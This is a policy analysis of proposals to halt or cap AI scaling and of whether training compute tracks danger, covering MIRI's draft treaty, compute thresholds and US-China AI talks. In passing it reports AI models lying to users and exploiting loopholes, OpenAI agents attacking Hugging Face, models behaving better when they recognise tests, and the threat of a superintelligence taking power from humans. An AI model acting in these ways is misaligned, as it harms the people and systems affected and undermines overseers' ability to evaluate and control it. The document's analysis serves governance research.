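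## Capping or halting further scaling

Disclosure laws, audits and sector rules all let developers keep training more capable models. Some researchers think these measures are inadequate and want governments to limit or stop scaling, because nobody can yet show that a much more capable system would be safe. A developer could meet every testing and reporting duty and still build something that people can't control.

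### The argument for stopping

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the argument in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their case rests on five premises:

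1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
2. They don't know how to give such a system the goals they intend.
3. A superintelligence with other goals could permanently take power from humans, which would plausibly lead to their extinction.
4. Nobody can predict how large a training run would produce a dangerous system.
5. No company or country can remove the danger by stopping alone.

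Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think progress from there to superintelligence might take months or a few years.

The premise about goals has the best evidence. A model's goals come from training, and nobody can interpret the trained network well enough to predict how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Despite developers' efforts, users still get around safeguards, and models still exploit loopholes and lie to users. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is another example. This evidence shows that present methods are unreliable, but not that better methods will fail on future systems. Scher and colleagues reply that developers haven't solved even the easier version of the problem.

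The extinction premise is much more contested. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure, and all the answers were opinions. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their argument would still hold if the chance were well below 10%, but someone who puts it near zero has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt.

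If nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, a limit on scaling has to be set well below the point where they might. It also has to be set early, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as any further training.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

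### A ceiling, a conditional halt or a slower pace

A treaty ceiling would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute and leave developers free to work below it.

A conditional halt would stop work on more capable systems until someone showed that it could continue safely. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for one such halt, a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably.

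Developers could agree to advance more slowly so that safety research and law could keep up. Companies would find this easier to accept because it requires no proof of safety. But if the MIRI argument is right, they would still reach the same danger, somewhat later. A conditional halt would require developers to prove safety first, which may take decades.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft combines a ceiling with a conditional halt. Its main limits are far lower than the thresholds in existing laws.

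| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Meta used about 38 times the allowed compute to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate in the draft, so it would have been illegal too. People could keep using existing models, but a company improving Llama could add only about 0.3% to its original training compute.

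To prevent secret training, the draft would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would need about four years to reach the ceiling. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval, in about 15 days, so a small company could carry out such a run without inspectors noticing. The draft counts machines as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections or work together on a task, which makes it harder to spread a large run over many small clusters.

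Governments would have to find existing chips and track new ones. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through supply records, compulsory reports, power data, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. They reject voluntary declarations because the US and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

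A fixed ceiling would become weaker every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years into the treaty would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A single invention could weaken the ceiling as much, with little warning.

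The draft therefore bans research that would make general models more capable or violations harder to detect, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The ban is still the draft's most intrusive demand, and probably its hardest to enforce, because a researcher can develop a better algorithm in small experiments that stay below every compute limit.

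An executive council would run the agreement, with the US and China as its first members. They would have to agree on every change, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. Either country could therefore stop the council from lowering the ceiling as algorithms improved, or from ending the halt.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first. If those failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, wording broad enough to include sabotage or military force. Enforcing the treaty against a data centre could therefore start a war.

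The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions for lifting them include several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

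### The pause button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe the "pause button" that a pause would need. It would combine hardware, records and laws, and they expect it to fail if any one of these is missing. One of them works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

The hardware would restrict what chips can do. For example, a chip could stop after a set number of operations or require a regularly renewed licence. The records would come from chip registers and customer checks, and the laws would add production quotas to export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to income tax. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it from wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. Likewise, a compute limit would need chips or suppliers that block most violations in advance, and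 inspectors who check for the rest.

They would use a compute threshold to trigger the pause because tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. But they would use broad ability tests to adjust the threshold. If a new model matched the best earlier score with less compute, regulators could lower it.

Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve avoids a ban on research, but inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold has to fall by a factor of 27 in three years. The necessary hardware is also years away, as are tamper-resistant meters.

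### Borrowing from nuclear treaties

Campaigners had drawn on arms control before either proposal appeared. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium based partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how two nuclear institutions might be adapted for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects countries to check that they don't divert material to weapons. An International AI Agency would spread the benefits of AI and monitor national safeguards. It could begin with joint model tests by government safety institutes and later try out data centre inspections.

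A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same role as the NPT. Only countries that followed the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, giving them a reason to accept inspections. Belfield wants these institutions to supervise frontier training, so large runs could continue, perhaps in a joint project between the US and its allies. MIRI would use similar inspections to stop large runs.

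AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, according to Belfield, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of dual-use good that nuclear exporters control.

But physics fixes roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many sites. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they can't tell by looking at an AI chip whether it is running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

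The NPT has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left. Most people consider the treaty a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single exception could be fatal, so the agreement it proposes would have to work far better than the NPT has.

The bargain also differs from the NPT's, which let the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members gave up the right to build them. MIRI would have the US and China give up a technology they are competing to lead. Scher and colleagues point to the ban on blinding laser weapons as a case where countries gave up a dangerous technology in advance. That precedent is modest, since blinding lasers have little commercial value and no government was counting on them for economic growth.

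### Rivals, power and lost benefits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. MIRI agrees that a country gains little by stopping alone, so the disagreement is about whether violations of an agreement could be detected.

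The low ceiling makes that harder. A run just over MIRI's limit would need only about 260 H100s for 90 days, which would cost around $8 million to buy. A state could hide that many chips fairly easily. A country that wanted to overtake the best existing models would need many more, unless it had also made secret progress on algorithms. Chip inspections therefore seem most useful against large violations, and the research ban would have to cover the rest.

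Critics also worry that a halt would give governments too much power. Officials would track chips, approve experiments and watch researchers, and one of the two states in charge would be authoritarian. Scher and colleagues admit that these powers could serve repression, but reply that a race to superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This reply works if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away or never comes, people would live under the new surveillance and gain little protection.

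How much benefit would be lost depends on the same question. People would keep today's general models and narrow tools, but they would forgo whatever better general models might contribute to medicine and science. A shorter pause would sacrifice less, and one way to shorten it would be to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might fail to solve the problem, and people would have to trust work from systems whose goals they couldn't check.

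Other critics would put the effort into defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Scher and colleagues support that but doubt it is enough, because attackers may have an advantage until defenders have repaired their systems, and some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

Pressure to slow down also came from inside the industry. Employees published a letter in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators within the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step.

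The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises concern evaluators, who can report how fast a company is moving but can't slow it down. An agreement between competitors to delay their products could also break antitrust law unless the government approved it.

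Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later sounded more worried than Zuckerberg had. In a 22 November essay, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so a treaty has little chance while he is in office.

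### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risks for several years, but not a limit on training. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for restrictions as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

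The release of Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel in spring 2026. China and the US held the first AI dialogue under their trade talks in September, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

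The planned US-China AI incident channel needs institutions that neither country fully has. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably qualify.

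On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

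Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the summit includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

As of early December, the United States and China have promised to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but nothing they have announced limits the size or speed of training. The next opportunity to agree on a limit is the G20 summit in Miami this month, where the leaders were expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements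 may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Sharing test methods and incident reports resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, but governments could do both indefinitely without moving on to a limit.

### What states would have to verify

| Proposal | What a state would have to verify | What would be hardest to detect or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty ceiling | That no training run exceeds the limit, that owners have declared all large clusters, and that chips running finished models aren't training new ones | A few hundred chips at an undeclared site |
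| Conditional halt | The same, plus that nobody is doing banned research and that the evidence of safety is good enough before work resumes | Small experiments, and whether a safety method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet |
| Slower pace | When developers start their main training runs, how much compute they use, and how much of their research AI carries out | Models that a company uses only internally |

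Slowing AI development would require the fewest inspections, but countries would first have to agree on how to measure the pace. If they measured training compute, a company could comply and still advance quickly through better algorithms. If they measured what models can do, they would need regular access to unreleased models, which are among the secrets the US and China most want to keep from each other. California's proposed cap on the computing power used to automate AI research avoids some of these problems because the state could inspect companies under its own laws, an authority that neither Washington nor Beijing has over the other's companies.

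## Does training compute track how dangerous a model is?

Compute thresholds and treaty ceilings both assume that a model becomes more dangerous as its developer uses more compute to train it. If that assumption is wrong, a law can miss a dangerous model below its threshold or burden the developer of a harmless one above it. Missed models are the bigger problem when a threshold serves as a first filter, the role Heim and Koessler defend. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

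### What scaling predicts well and badly

Training compute predicts a model's average error, or loss, very well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss before training finished, using runs with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It also forecast how often the model would solve a set of short programming problems, but it couldn't forecast every skill. On one task, which tests whether a model judges a past decision unfairly by its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

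Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, found a similar contrast in the GPT-3 family. Loss fell smoothly as the models grew, but accuracy on three-digit addition rose abruptly. It was below 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues collected many abilities that they called emergent. Smaller models lack these abilities and larger ones have them, so nobody could forecast them by extending the results of the smaller models. In one test, models had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, which suggested that scale didn't help, but Google's PaLM succeeded at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The training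 compute at which an ability suddenly appeared also differed between model families. Three-digit addition appeared at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in GPT-3 and at about 10^23 in Google's LaMDA.

### Whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

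| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column increases steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden gains in GPT-3's arithmetic became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

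This explains the graphs well, but it is less reassuring about danger. An attack on a computer network may also need ten steps to go right, and a successful attack does the same harm even if the attacker's model had been improving smoothly at each of them. Smooth improvement does offer a better chance of a warning, since a tester who measures the separate steps could see progress before any complete attack succeeds.

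Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some abilities stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task makes the jump in ability appear at a smaller scale, and used this to predict abilities in models with up to four times as much compute. That gives about a year's notice at the growth rate Kumar and Manning use for total AI computing. This method helps only if testers already know which ability to look for.

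### Loss as an alternative to compute

If ability follows loss, a regulator could measure loss directly instead of counting operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something close to this in late 2026. He published the company's figures for log-perplexity, another name for the loss of a base model (one that has finished pre-training but not post-training). Under his proposal, developers would agree on a level they would not go below until they could monitor their models better.

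A lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. So even with a very good forecast of a model's loss, a regulator would have to guess how dangerous the model would be.

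Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, answered on 4 December that pre-training loss is not enough to contain the risks. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many ability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
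|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The main reason is that developers apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, so it can make a model much more capable without changing the base model's loss. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, which is consistent with that claim.

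But pre-training has started to matter more again. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3. A loss limit would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, but much less of it in 2026.

A limit based on loss would also be hard to apply to several companies. Loss depends on the test text and on how a developer splits it into tokens, and OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test text. Developers could correct for differences in tokens by measuring loss per byte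 of text, but they would still have to agree on a shared secret test set.

### Hooker's critique and the defenders' answer

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

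Much of her case is that a count of training operations misses other ways to improve a model. Better data, instruction tuning, access to tools and more computation per answer can all help while adding little or no training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* that most of the techniques they examined improved test results by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The techniques that needed further training usually cost less than 1% of the original run.

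Hooker also objected that governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26. In 2024 the 10^26 threshold covered hardly any released model, so the American rule targeted future systems and did nothing about models already causing harm. She expected fixed thresholds to become outdated. If governments used compute at all, she wanted a threshold that moves with the models released each year and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

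Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, also call compute a crude proxy. But they could reply that many of the critics' examples compare a new small model with an old large one. A developer that finds a better method can use it on a large model too, so the most capable model each year may still be among the largest. A threshold that covers the most capable models would then serve its purpose even if it ranks the others badly.

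OpenAI's recent models weaken the case that training compute tracks how dangerous a model is. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable and came out about six months later. Epoch AI's explanation was that extra post-training brought a better return at the time, and it expected OpenAI's next major model to be bigger again. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same change over a longer period. OpenAI increased pre-training by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. It increased pre-training another tenfold for GPT-4.5, but soon retired that model.

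This case shows that the most capable model is not always the largest, even within one company. But it may have been a temporary exception while developers learned a new technique on their existing models.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

The most direct evidence so far came on 4 December from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some used far less. He attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Kaplan disclosed the same information that day.

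If McCandlish is right, the American threshold excludes some of the world's most capable models. Even if a larger model makes Anthropic a frontier developer under California law, the company would not have to produce release reports for its smaller models.

There are reasons to be careful with the claim. McCandlish gave no total for any model, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Those exceptions might be the models that worry people most, such as the largest in the Mythos line. A defender of the threshold could then reply that it had caught the models that mattered. Outsiders can't check this without the models' names and totals.

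He also did not say how the compute was counted. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the California Department of Technology. If Anthropic counted only pre-training, some of its totals would be too low. If it trained smaller models on text from larger ones, their totals would also depend on whether it included the compute used to generate that text.

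Anthropic has an interest in how people read the figures, but it isn't clear which reading would benefit it. It had recently sold shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company is efficient. Since June it has also asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he admits he can't see the rivals' figures.

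An earlier statement from Anthropic fits the new one. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in a note reposted by Willison (2025) that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Heim and Koessler put a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, so the reported cost is roughly consistent with the reported compute. But Anthropic also said then that future models would be much bigger, and most of the 2026 models apparently still didn't pass 10^26.

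One of McCandlish's examples, the Hugging Face attack, is weaker than the rest. He claimed that the attack fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold alone. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reporting threshold depends mainly on the harm done, so a lower compute threshold would not have changed the outcome. The case supports a broader definition of an incident.

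### Distillation and copying

In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared two ways of training a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, brought its score on a mathematics competition to 47%. Distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the same base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, brought it to 73%.

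Distilling a frontier model can also be cheap. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) supposes that a developer needs a trillion tokens from the model to capture most of what it can do, though he says he has no idea whether that is the right number. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $25 million. Training a 30-billion-parameter student model on them would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold.

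Developers try to prevent this by hiding their models' chains of thought. Dwarkesh doubts it will work, because a customer can ask the model to write out its reasoning in its answer, and an agent that edits files on the customer's computer reveals its methods as it works.

A distilled model may still be worse than the model it copies. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its own reasoning model without distillation because it believed that imitated abilities are quicker to get but harder to steer. Microsoft was promoting its own model, so it had a reason to disparage distillation. Being hard to steer would also do little to make a distilled model safer if it had copied the ability to break into computers.

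Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the cyber ability that closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The finding doesn't show how much compute Z.ai used or whether it distilled another model, but it does mean that a law that covers only the leading model will soon miss others with similar ability, unless they also cross the compute threshold.

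### Gains from inference compute

A user can also get more out of a trained model by letting it work for longer. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2023 that, for some tasks, developers could use about a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then match one trained with 10^26 on those tasks.

Using a model on a single problem takes little compute compared with a training run. Generating a billion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter network uses about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold and doesn't count toward any training threshold. At the price in Dwarkesh's example, it would cost $25,000, which is a lot for a petty criminal but not for a government.

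Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that this changes who can be dangerous. He found that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought productively. On OpenAI's charts for o1, increasing inference compute 100-fold helped about as much as increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold.

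If Ord is right, getting the best performance from a model is expensive every time. At first, this limits how many people can use a new ability to cause harm, and it gives regulators another reason to watch large customers of cloud providers. It also means that a model's danger depends on how long it is allowed to work, so a model may pass a test that gives it ten minutes but could do real damage if given a week.

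### How quickly a threshold erodes

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP can be built with 10^25 after

t = 12 × ln(10) / ln(r) months

because the requirement has to fall tenfold.

| Improvement per year | Months until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
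|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 15 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 7 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared the published losses of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. The margin of error is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Because the estimate is based on loss, it largely leaves out gains from post-training.

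The rate of about 6 comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses models' results on many tests to place them on a common scale. This scale captures some of what loss misses, but the rate relies on estimates of training compute that companies often don't confirm.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued for the highest rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He looked at how much less compute later developers needed to match earlier models' scores. Later developers can distil the leading model and choose training data that resembles the tests, so part of this rate may reflect copying or narrow preparation. Only the copying matters to a regulator, because a copy can be as harmful as the original, while narrow preparation raises test scores more than ability.

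Extrapolating any of these rates for long is risky. Suppose an ability needed 10^26 operations of training compute in October 2023, when the 10^26 threshold was set. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, the ability would need about 3 × 10^24 operations in December 2026, already below the EU's threshold. If it fell 60-fold a year, the ability would need about 2 × 10^20, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. That is hard to believe, so the highest rate probably describes short periods of catching up to a recent leader.

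In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main inventions of the past decade on small models. Those inventions explained less than a tenfold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' work implied. Much of the benefit appeared only at large scale. A regulator who applied the frontier's rate of improvement to small models would therefore overestimate how quickly they become dangerous.

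MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* goes further and argues that a lack of computing power, rather than of algorithms, probably held AI back. Claude Shannon had described the statistical prediction of text by 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt built a forerunner of today's networks in 1957, but neither had nearly enough computing power. On this view, compute still determines who reaches a new ability first, while algorithms determine how cheaply others can follow. Both can be true, and together they suggest that a fixed threshold becomes less effective after a government sets it.

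### Dangerous abilities and dangerous behaviour

All of these measures concern what a model can do, but danger also depends on what it tends to do, and larger models may be less prone to harmful behaviour. IT之家 reports that recent Anthropic system cards show lower scores for misaligned behaviour in larger models, with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

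The larger models may still be more dangerous overall, because an agent that misbehaves half as often may do more harm if it can break into ten times as many systems. Kaplan also warns that models have become better at recognising tests, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know they are being tested. Still, a smaller model with weaker safeguards could be more dangerous than a larger one, and measuring training compute would not reveal that.

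### Alternatives to a fixed line

Each alternative corrects one kind of error at the risk of another.

| Trigger | Dangerous models it could miss | Harmless models it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed line | Those that later methods make possible with even less compute | A growing number of ordinary commercial models |
| Line that falls by formula | Those whose methods improve faster than the formula assumes | Models from ever smaller companies |
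| Line that follows the largest run | Models that were dangerous last year and still are | The largest models, even if tests find little risk |
| Capability test | Those whose testers fail to bring out an ability | Those that pass an exam but can't help in a real attack |
| Number of users | Models that a company uses only internally | Popular models with modest abilities |
| Any one of several tests | Fewest | Most |

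Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic proposes, is the simplest change. But it would offset only the past 25, 15 or 7 months of algorithmic progress, depending on the estimate, so legislators would soon have to lower it again. Many more developers would also need to file reports. Even at 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models to exceed the threshold by 2030.

An automatic formula avoids the repeated votes, if the law allows one, but someone has to choose the rate. Suppose a legislature assumes threefold improvement a year and the real figure is six. After two years, the threshold is 1.1 × 10^25, but training a model with the ability it was meant to catch takes only 2.8 × 10^24, so the threshold is four times too high. The opposite mistake would make it four times too low and catch companies that pose no new danger. Hooker's moving threshold requires no forecast,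 but it would lift the duties attached to a dangerous model as soon as enough larger ones appeared.

Capability tests are a much closer measure of danger. They would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, whereas loss did not. Kaplan wants to combine them with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. He also wants developers to wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. All of this is expensive to do for every model, and most of it can happen only once a model exists. Developers would also have a reason to run weak tests if finding strong capabilities brought new duties.

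The number of users is a good trigger for regulating risks of dependence but a poor one for the other risks. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when they had no ordinary users.

Combining measures can reduce these errors, but the result depends on whether a model has to meet one condition or all of them. Bommasani and colleagues favour combining ability, number of commercial users and level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. A law that applies to models meeting any one of these conditions will miss few dangerous models but cover many harmless ones. A law that applies only to models meeting all of them will exempt a powerful model with few commercial users.

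California will have to weigh these choices soon, because its Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and company spending meet those criteria better than tests of ability do. The criteria still allow the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommend, with a low compute threshold as its first stage. A power like the EU's to designate unusual models below the threshold would catch some of the models that this design misses.

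### Evidence that would settle the dispute

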